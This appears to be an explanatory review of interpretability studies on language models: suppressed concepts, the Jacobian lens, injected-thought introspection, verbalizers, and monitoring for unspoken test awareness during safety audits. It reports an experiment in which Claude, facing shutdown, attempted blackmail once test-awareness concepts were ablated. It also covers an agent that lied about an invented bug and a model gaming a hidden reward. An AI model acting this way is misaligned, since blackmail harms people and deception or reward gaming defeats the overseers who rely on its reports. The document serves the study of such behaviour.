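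Short jokes showed no leakage. Opus told the same joke about atoms for eleven of the fifteen secrets, so those jokes could not reveal which secret it held. A story involves many choices of setting, character and image, and even a slight preference can affect any of them. Another concept can also reduce the secret's influence. When the researchers told Llama 4 to focus on a second word instead, readers could no longer detect the secret (51%) but could detect the second word (71%).

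### What remains of a forbidden concept

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) examined both activations and outputs. They wrote 136 prompts covering 17 concepts. For the concept "white bear", one prompt was "Describe an arctic environment". Each prompt came in five versions. For the white bear prompts, one version had no instruction about what to mention, and the other four added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to allude to a large white Arctic mammal, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

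The main experiments used the open model Llama-3.1-8B. With activations averaged over the text, probes at the first layer gave the concept an average score of 0.79 when the prompt forbade it, 0.76 when the prompt asked for it, and 0.16 when the prompt left it out. The large gap between forbidding the concept and leaving it out is weak evidence of suppression, because the prohibition contains the words "white bear" and an early layer carries little beyond the identity of each token. A probe could detect those words whatever the model did with them later. Forbidding only the description still gave a score of 0.66, but a description of a polar bear also evokes the concept.

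The outputs are a better test of whether the concept affects behaviour:

| Instruction | Average similarity of the output to the concept | Outputs that name the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10% |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48% |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Do not mention an unrelated concept | 0.299 | 12% |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the forbidden concept still influences the text, because forbidding it gave slightly more similar outputs than no instruction did. They express the size of this effect as Cohen's d:

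d = average difference between matched outputs / standard deviation of those differences

The effect here was small (d = 0.23). But outputs were even more similar to the concept when the model had to avoid something unrelated. Compared with that condition, forbidding the concept itself made outputs less similar to it (d = −0.26).

The researchers dropped outputs that named the forbidden concept, which complicates both comparisons. The 0% in the table is therefore a result of the method. The average for this condition covers 375 outputs, compared with 408 in the others. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the true rate was 8%, close to the 10% with no instruction. Outputs that named the concept stayed in the comparison groups and probably raised their averages, so the experiment doesn't settle whether forbidding a concept moves the text towards or away from it.

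The probes also did not show the rebound that Wegner found in people. Overall, scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when the prompt forbade it, and lowest when the prompt didn't mention it. The paper describes its evidence as correlational and suggests interventions as the next step.

### Swapping a step in the reasoning

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues extended the spider experiment to 50 questions that each require an unspoken intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success if the answer matching the new concept became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

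The swap might insert the answer directly, without changing any reasoning, if the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

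The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder changed it 28% of the time. When they held the concept's J-space component at its original value, swapping the remainder changed the answer only 6% of the time. Most of the effect on the answer therefore went through the J-space component, which was available for the model to report.

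An unspoken concept can also affect the words that come before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced earlier words. This is only one couplet, but it provides causal evidence, which the story probes of Dong and colleagues do not.

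Many swaps fail, and the failures have a pattern. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" and asked for the country's capital, language or continent. They did the same with months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. They could predict success from how strongly the original concept was present, which they measured as its average cosine similarity with the activations:

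loading of c = average of (h · v_c) / (‖h‖ ‖v_c‖)

Swaps worked most reliably for countries, which had the highest loading, and poorly for number words, which had the lowest. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for single number words.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to see what Claude would do without a concept it normally held. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles email at a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As Claude read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

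The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. In 71% of runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. They then removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and fragments related to testing, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Claude now called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

We should expect some of the drop from 71% to 3%, because removing the vector for "scenario" makes a model less likely to write "scenario", whatever it has inferred about its situation. The blackmail attempts are better evidence that the concepts affected Claude's decision, because none of the removed words describes blackmail. Claude still declined in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one of its reasons for behaving well.

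The comparison is with an intact model, so general damage may have contributed to the result. A control that removed 28 unrelated concepts of similar strength would help rule this out.

In another experiment, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" when somebody interrupted a task to ask them, then tested it on tasks with no interruption. In one test, an agent had invented a software bug and had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (a full admission) to 1 (an outright lie), the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

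After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while the model read these tasks. Removing 176 related words undid most of the improvement, raising the trained model's score to 0.22, but did not make the original model less honest; its score stayed at 0.25. On a second test, the removal made both models more deceptive. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original's from 0.38 to 0.48, so the training explains only part of the effect on that test.

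### Concepts that matter only under another question

Sometimes a concept has no visible effect until a particular question comes up. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to Claude's activations while it read a message asking whether it could detect an implanted thought. Claude didn't mention lightning until the point in its reply where it said what the thought was.

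To report the added concept, the model has to carry it from the message to its reply. Switching off the small set of attention heads that copy J-space contents between positions cut the rate at which Claude reported the concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce the rate.

The effect of the swap also depended on the question for the Spanish passage, one of eight in the experiment. After the swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude named a French author, translated "hello" as "Bonjour" and gave the franc as the country's old currency. But it kept writing Spanish, and it still noticed when someone inserted a French sentence into the passage, although the swap should have made that sentence seem to belong.

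The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the activations for the passage still represented Spanish, and Claude could have used those to continue the text. The result shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the component at the question tokens, but Claude might still need a readable "Spanish" somewhere.

The swap of line lengths covered every position, but it has a different weakness. Across eleven passages, the lens showed almost no numbers when Claude only had to continue the text with lines of the right width. A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts, which changes almost nothing when both strengths are near zero, so it is not surprising that the line breaks didn't move. Still, a monitor that relied on the lens would have missed the width, which Claude was using to break its lines.

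### An objection the model does not make

In another case, the concept is easy to read but the output seems to contradict it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When the model had a clear preference, they started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards.

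After the researchers forced an option on Claude, it went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and ended its answer there in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

The control conditions make "BUT" look even less useful as a predictor, because it was strongest where Claude was least likely to object. When the researchers started the answer with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly didn't fit the person making it, "BUT" was much weaker, yet Claude corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case and argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time.

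Gurnee and colleagues interpret "BUT" as an unspoken objection, which fits the finding that it was much weaker in the base model. It could also be preparation for an ordinary concession, since an argument for cheap food might include "but animal welfare also matters". Removing the vector would help distinguish these interpretations. If Claude then argued more one-sidedly, the concept would be affecting the text in a way that counting objections misses.

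Similarly, in the blackmail scenario, "leverage" was readable in Claude's activations and Claude had noticed an opportunity for blackmail, but it never attempted blackmail when its activations were left unaltered. Understanding the emails is enough to bring up the concept, just as reading a crime novel makes a person think about murder.

### Conditions for an effect

Three conditions explain many of these results. The concept must be strong enough and present in the layers where the model would use it, and the task must call for flexible use, such as naming the concept or using it in a further step of reasoning.

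| Concept and task | Readable in the lens? | Flexible use? | Effect of changing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step in a question | Yes | Yes | New answer in 54–70% of cases |
| Planned rhyme | Yes | Yes | Earlier words change |
| Number word in a question | Weakly | Yes | Little |
| "Spanish", when naming an author | Yes | Yes | New author |
| "Spanish", when continuing the passage | Yes | No | None |
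| Line length, when breaking lines | No | No | None |
| Signs of a test, in the blackmail scenario | Yes | Probably | Blackmail attempts in 7% of runs |
| "BUT", after a forced choice | Yes | Unclear | Not tested |

Strength helps explain why swapping number words works poorly, but it isn't enough on its own. The word "Spanish" was about as readable in the tasks where changing it did nothing as in those where changing it had an effect.

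The clearest evidence about layers comes from one example task. Claude needed J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept and those in later layers to name it. Removing a concept from the earlier layers can therefore disrupt avoidance without affecting naming, so ablating it in one band of layers doesn't show that it is unused in the others. Most of the other interventions covered a whole band, so they provide less evidence of where in the network a concept matters.

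To test flexible use more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero when they removed vectors across the most layers. It also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could reread its intermediate results.

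The secret-word stories suggest that an unspoken concept can affect the output only if the task also leaves a choice open. A preference for violins can affect the setting of a story but not a stock joke about atoms. The concept may also have to compete with what is already written. After a forced choice, the text already commits Claude to one side, which may outweigh whatever "BUT" represents.

Flexible use is the hardest condition to apply in advance. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could mean that a task survives without it. With that definition, the condition could never fail. A fair test would have people sort new tasks into flexible and automatic before anyone ran the ablation. They might well group finding the odd one out with completing an analogy, since both involve comparing words, but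 the ablation badly damaged analogy completion and barely affected finding the odd one out.

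## Asking the model and decoding its activations

A researcher can swap "spider" for "ant" only after guessing that the model is holding "spider". A more direct way to find out which concepts a model is holding is to ask it. Another is to give its activations to a second model, called a verbalizer, which describes them in ordinary language.

One correct answer from either method is poor evidence, because a model that always answers "elephant" is right whenever the concept happens to be an elephant. To judge a method, researchers need two rates for each concept c:

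hit rate: H = P(method names c | c is present)

false-alarm rate: F = P(method names c | c is absent)

The value of a positive answer also depends on how common the concept is. If c is present in a share π of cases, then:

P(c is present | method names c) = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

When a concept is rare, false alarms matter more than misses. If a concept is present in 1% of cases, and a method has a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, only about 6% of its positive answers are correct. Doubling the hit rate raises that to 12%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead raises it to 67%.

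Measuring either rate requires knowing when the concept is present, which nobody knows for a model in ordinary use.

### Injecting a thought

Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this problem by putting the concepts there deliberately. The vector for a concept is the difference between two recordings of the model's activations:

v_c = h(text with the concept) − h(text without it)

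For example, subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters gives a vector for "all caps". Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it read the question and answered. The model replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said so immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

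Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production versions of Claude never claimed to detect one, but that is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The low rate also depends on how Anthropic trained the model. VentureBeat reports that some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, often reported injected thoughts when there were none. It also reports that models tended to miss weak injections, while strong injections affected the whole response. Lindsey told the outlet that the 20% rate came under hard conditions, since Claude's training had never included such a task, but he also warned against believing all of a model's statements about itself.

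An accurate report isn't necessarily introspection. Lindsey sets four criteria:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It is grounded, so it would change if the internal state changed.
3. The influence is internal, so the model isn't working out its state by reading its own output.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one fails the first criterion. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but may only be repeating what it learned in training, which fails the second. A model that researchers steer towards one topic may recognize, after a few sentences, that it keeps returning to that topic, which fails the third.

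The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the push made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed any injected thought. Pushing it towards "love" doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely, so a correct "yes" suggests that the model has registered something about its own state. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

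Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a grounded report can still be false. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Claude called it an accident. But when they also injected "bread" into the activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. It hadn't chosen the word in either case. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, as the second criterion requires, but was false when those activations had been altered.

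### Where "elephant" comes from

The production models hardly ever falsely report a detection on their own, but researchers can make them do so by writing the first half of the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing but started Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens already showed "elephant" while Claude was reading the question, at the comma after "If so".

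This suggested to the researchers that Claude finds its answer partly by looking back at the words that were ready for report in the prompt. The "lightning" experiment supports this. Claude's rate of naming concepts that the researchers had added to the user's message fell from 0.54 to 0.09 without the attention heads that relay J-space contents.

Something similar happens without injection. In seven prompts, a user asked the model to think of an item from some category but not reveal it yet. While the model was still reading the request, the lens usually ranked the model's eventual answer at or near the top. This usually didn't happen with the base model.

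"Elephant" is therefore a false alarm if the question is whether someone injected a thought, but it is a correct answer to which concept is ready for report, because the lens found "elephant" in the activations. The model may produce a correct "lightning" and an incorrect "elephant" by the same process, naming whichever suitable word is most available from the prompt. If so, its answer is good evidence of which concept is active but poor evidence of how that concept became active.

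### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They scored detection (the model reports noticing a thought) separately from identification (it names the injected concept), and counted only coherent answers. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4–54% of injections and identified 1–14%, while Llama detected 4–32% and identified 1–13%. Neither model reported a thought in the trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

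Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect "trumpets" to produce guesses such as "music", but they defaulted to ordinary words instead. If the researchers had injected "apple", Qwen would have been correct many times without any insight into its activations.

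The explanation for "elephant" doesn't easily account for "apple". When Qwen read the same question without an injection, the logit lens gave "apple" a probability of at most 0.014% at any layer. But when asked to "name a word", Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Once it has claimed to detect something, Qwen may treat the question about injected thoughts as a request for any word. The Jacobian lens might still find "apple" where the logit lens did not.

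Three further experiments separate detection from identification:

- **Priming.** The researchers made the model acknowledge the instructions with the injected word, such as "Bread.", instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's detection rate by at most 11 percentage points, and its identification rate by as much as 18 (from 6% to 24% at one layer). Identification gained more than detection at every layer in both models. Priming without an injection caused no false alarms.
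- **Stopping early.** When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected almost as many injections. But it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer on average. Its correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

These results are consistent with the model first detecting something unusual and then guessing what it is, while the continuing injection makes one word increasingly likely. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

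The false-alarm rate of zero was measured only on models without an injection, and it is too low for models with one, because injection also makes them agree with some false claims. At one layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it said that another model had received an injection about as often as it said so of itself. Plain questions with an obvious negative answer didn't produce this bias. In the best layers, Qwen still reported an injection into itself more often than it agreed with any of these other claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reports.

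### Introspection or a primed guess

Other experiments suggest that models can recover some of the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the context and stopped injecting them before the model answered. The model denied any injection, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A low hit rate can therefore be due as much to a poor question as to a lack of information.

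Lederman and Mahowald found the same kind of suppression. When their models answered "no" after an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Training may strongly affect what a model reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was moderate, with no false positives, across a range of prompts, and was strongest when the model was in its trained role as an assistant.

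Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also measured how much information the model's answers carried about which of nine concepts they had injected. The better prompt raised this mutual information from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the 3.2 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly. A mechanism that detected only a disturbance, and not which concept caused it, could not account for this much information.

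Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept such as "bread" makes the model more likely to name it, whether or not the model recognises it, because traces of the concept can persist in the model's memory of the context. Similarly, a word stem can bring "table" to mind for someone who doesn't remember having seen that word. On this view, the model introspects when it reports that something is odd, but makes a primed guess when it names the concept.

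A comparison modelled on Jacoby's tasks could help decide whether a model has access to an injected thought or is guessing. Researchers could inject "lightning" into two copies of the model, then ask one to name the injected thought and the other to name any word. If both said "lightning" equally often, asking about the thought would not help the model identify it. Researchers could also inject "lightning" while putting "bread" in the text. A model with access to the injected thought should tell the two apart, while a guessing model should often choose "bread".

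A primed guess may be good enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts are active. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate can still be measured, and it can beat chance by a wide margin. But the guess doesn't support the rest of the model's account. Lindsey suspects that Claude made up details such as the injected thought feeling "overly intense", because the experiment can confirm only the detection and the concept.

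Most questions people want to ask a model have no injected answer to check its reply against. For instance, Claude ordinarily uses the language of experience when researchers ask it to narrate its stream of consciousness. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position in an early part of the band, and these narrations became flat and mechanical. Disturbances of equal size had little effect, so the reports depend on the J-space. But the removal also flattened Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance, so it seems to affect how Claude writes about experience in general. We can't tell from this whether the original narrations were accurate.

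### Training a model to read activations

A verbalizer does not rely on the target model's willingness or ability to report. The simplest verbalizers, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE (both from 2024), need no training. They take an activation from one text and insert it into a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", so that the model completes the sentence using whatever information the activation carries. The results are often poor because the model has to process the activation in a place where it wouldn't normally occur.

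LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains the verbalizer to answer questions. The researchers run the target model on a text, record its activations at one layer, and feed them into the first layer of the verbalizer along with a question. They choose questions whose answers they already know from the text. If a hidden instruction tells the target to talk like a pirate, for example, the question might ask what role it is playing. Training then makes the right answer more likely by minimising:

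loss = −log P(answer | question, activations)

Activation oracles are verbalizers of the same type. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who named them, found that the oracles answered questions better if they first learned to reconstruct the text that produced the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with all these methods, researchers can train the verbalizer only on questions they can answer, and must hope that it generalises to the ones they can't.

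A much cheaper approach leaves the language model frozen and trains only a small adapter between the activation and the model. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, trained adapters on pairs of concept vectors and labels. The simplest one multiplies the vector by a single number s and adds a fixed vector b:

adapter(v) = sv + b

With this adapter, the model's first answer for a vector's topic was right 94% of the time, compared with 1% without training. Most of the improvement (85%) came from b alone. Since b is the same for every input, it contains no information about which topic a vector represents. It presumably shifts the vector into a range the model can process, which would mean that the untrained methods failed mainly because of the format. The 94% is a hit rate, and the matching false-alarm rate would be how often the model confidently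 names a topic for a vector that has none.

Natural-language autoencoders don't need labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to turn it back into h. The aim is to minimise the average squared error:

loss = E ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

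Copies of a language model can't interpret raw activations without training, so in the first of two training stages, the researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Descriptions at this stage let the reconstructor explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

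In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that let the reconstructor reproduce the original most closely. The reconstructor also continues to train on the new descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style keeps the text readable. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

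| Verbalizer | What researchers train | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Nothing, if both models are the same | – |
| LatentQA | The whole verbalizer | Correct answers to questions about the text |
| Activation oracle | The whole verbalizer | Reconstructing the text, then correct answers |
| Adapter | A few thousand numbers | Correct labels for concept vectors |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A verbalizer and a reconstructor | Descriptions that allow the activation to be rebuilt |

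The autoencoder's loss doesn't require descriptions to be true. It rewards a false description that helps the reconstructor, and because the two models learn together, they can develop conventions that mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often had the right theme but the wrong details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might wrongly claim that the text mentions a particular king. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes.

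They also tested whether a description corresponded to something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and replaced related words, such as "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were clumsy, but random text would be unlikely to produce the intended animal.

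### Does a verbalizer reveal more than the prompt?

A verbalizer can also be right for the wrong reason. If the target reads "the animal that spins webs" and the verbalizer answers "spider", it may have read the concept "spider" from the activations. It may also have recovered the prompt from the activations and worked out the answer itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it only by looking inside the model. One way to measure it is to compare the verbalizer with a model that sees only the text:

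privileged gain = accuracy with activations − accuracy with the text alone

Li and colleagues first ran this comparison on questions that earlier researchers had used to test verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA and the same type of model given only the text both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the model given only the text did better, averaging 68% against the verbalizer's 61%. Patchscopes scored much lower with both models. High accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't show whether the verbalizer is reading the target's knowledge.

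They then checked whether activations contain enough of the prompt to make this shortcut possible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary model that saw no activations. When the reconstructions used the activations from every position in a layer, this two-step method matched the LatentQA verbalizer on most of the tasks. Reconstructions from a single activation lost more of the text, but the method still matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

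The most direct test used facts that only the target model could have learned. The researchers invented people with a home country, favourite food, favourite sport and so on, and trained target models on their biographies. When the details fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, the verbalizer scored no more than 8% on food, drink, music, sport or board games, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. In a third version, with invented names and details, both kinds of verbalizer scored zero.

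To test whether the verbalizers failed only because their training data lacked the invented vocabulary, Li and colleagues trained one on biographies from the same fictional world before training it to read activations, but it still scored zero. A simple probe on the target's activations scored 25%, compared with 10% by chance, so the activations contained at least some of the information.

The comparison favours the probe, which only had to choose from a list of up to ten answers, while the verbalizer had to produce the right answer without a list. A score of 25% also suggests that the activations carried the facts only weakly. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and early verbalizers, and tested the first fifteen layers. They show that a fluent and plausible description can come entirely from the verbalizer's own knowledge, and that a test has to rule this out. They don't show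 that verbalizers can never convey privileged information.

Later work answers part of the objection. To control for what the models already knew, Pepper and colleagues compared their adapters with descriptions that the models wrote when prompted in words. As the models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the ability to interpret vectors improved faster than this knowledge. The adapters also found intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader can infer such a concept from the prompt alone, such as a spider from the question about webs.

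A stronger case comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same early signs in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

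The descriptions led researchers to the cause, a set of faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Someone reading only the English message would have little reason to expect a Russian reply, so the description probably did contain privileged information. The control from Li and colleagues would strengthen the case. Researchers could give a model the same messages without the activations and count how often it predicts the right language.

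### How well the tools agree

Two methods with different weaknesses provide better evidence when they find the same concept than either does alone. The Jacobian lens lists separate words and doesn't need a second language model, so it can't produce a connected account, whether true or invented. A natural-language autoencoder writes whole sentences, but they may be wrong. *Verbalizable Representations* compares what the two methods show about whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

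Gurnee and colleagues reduced the lens to a single score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. They applied it to automated safety tests, at the points where Claude was about to respond. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 such points as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The researchers compared all 198 with 594 unflagged points. The lens score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.853, meaning a randomly chosen flagged point scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time.

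An AUC of 0.853 is substantial agreement for such a crude score, but it isn't enough to find rare cases. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the lens could catch about 77% of the points the autoencoder flagged while also picking out 23% of the rest. Across all 94,000 points, that would be about 150 of the 198 flagged points and more than 21,000 unflagged ones. A stricter cut-off that picked out only 1% of the unflagged points would still include more than 900 of them, and would catch only about 40 of the 198. These calculations assume the autoencoder is correct, and nobody knows whether it is.

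The researchers therefore looked for signs that the score tracks awareness of a test, rather than just agreeing with another tool. When they steered the model towards treating a conversation as a test, the score rose in all six sets of tasks, and it fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets they tried, and the drop was reliable in eight. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude. The model may not have recognised the other six as tests, or may have recognised them in a form that two words can't capture.

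In a broader comparison, an AI agent investigated six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged eighteen claims about what the model represented. In one transcript, researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without comment. The agent could ask for a reading at any token from either the Jacobian lens at a single layer, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. A language model scored each judgement out of ten, with five points for the right answer and five for the evidence.

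The agent with the lens did about as well as the one with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. It did worse on the other two:

| Transcript | Jacobian lens | Natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude answers "42" after a user asks for an odd number, having seen that even numbers earn a reward | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

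In the first case, one claim concerned whether Claude registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the agent called the evidence weak. The words were relevant, but a list of words can't show that one thing achieved another. In the second case, the agent had to judge whether Claude represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions, so the agent said no.

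This contest favoured the natural-language autoencoder because the answer key came from a study that had used the same kind of tool, so its score of 10.0 partly measures agreement with that tool. For the Russian message, though, the faulty training data and the champagne experiment provide some independent support. The lens may have missed Russian because the agent could read only one layer. Claude may also have held the user's supposed language in a form that guided its reply but that it could not readily report, much as it used the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens.

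Anthropic has used such tools to check a model before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first investigated the Russian reply during the company's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations*, call the Jacobian lens a useful but incomplete addition to such audits, partly because harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space.

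## Withheld knowledge and how it differs from a passing association

A model is withholding something when it knows a fact that bears on a question someone has asked and is disposed not to say it. Finding the word "fraud" in the model's activations isn't enough to show this.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions that give the wholesale price of a kettle, £12, and tell it to keep the price confidential. A customer asks what the shop paid, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss that. It would reply similarly if the customer reworded the question, and it would give the price if the shop removed the confidentiality instruction. This pattern makes the withholding a disposition, whereas a single silence could be an accident. The chatbot withholds the price without deceiving anyone, but if it said "I don't know", it would also be lying.

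### Cases that look like withholding

Small changes to the example break one or more of the conditions:

| Case | Does it know the price? | Does the price bear on the question? | Is it disposed not to say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding: the customer asks what the shop paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignorance: nobody gave the chatbot the price | No | Yes | No |
| Irrelevance: the customer asks what colours are available | Yes | No | Doesn't matter here |
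| Failed retrieval: the price was in its training data, but it can't recall it | Stored only | Yes | No |
| Role-play: the customer asks it to play a shopkeeper with made-up prices | Yes | No | Only within the game |
| Rejected idea: it considers £10, then sees that this was last year's price | Not from "£10" | Yes | No |

Role-play can leave traces that look like withheld knowledge. *Verbalizable Representations* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the Jacobian lens as the model's turn began, but not when it spoke as Claude, and never in the base model. An unspoken "fictional" can therefore accompany a performance that the user requested. But if the user steps out of the story and asks a sincere question, staying in character could become a way of withholding the answer.

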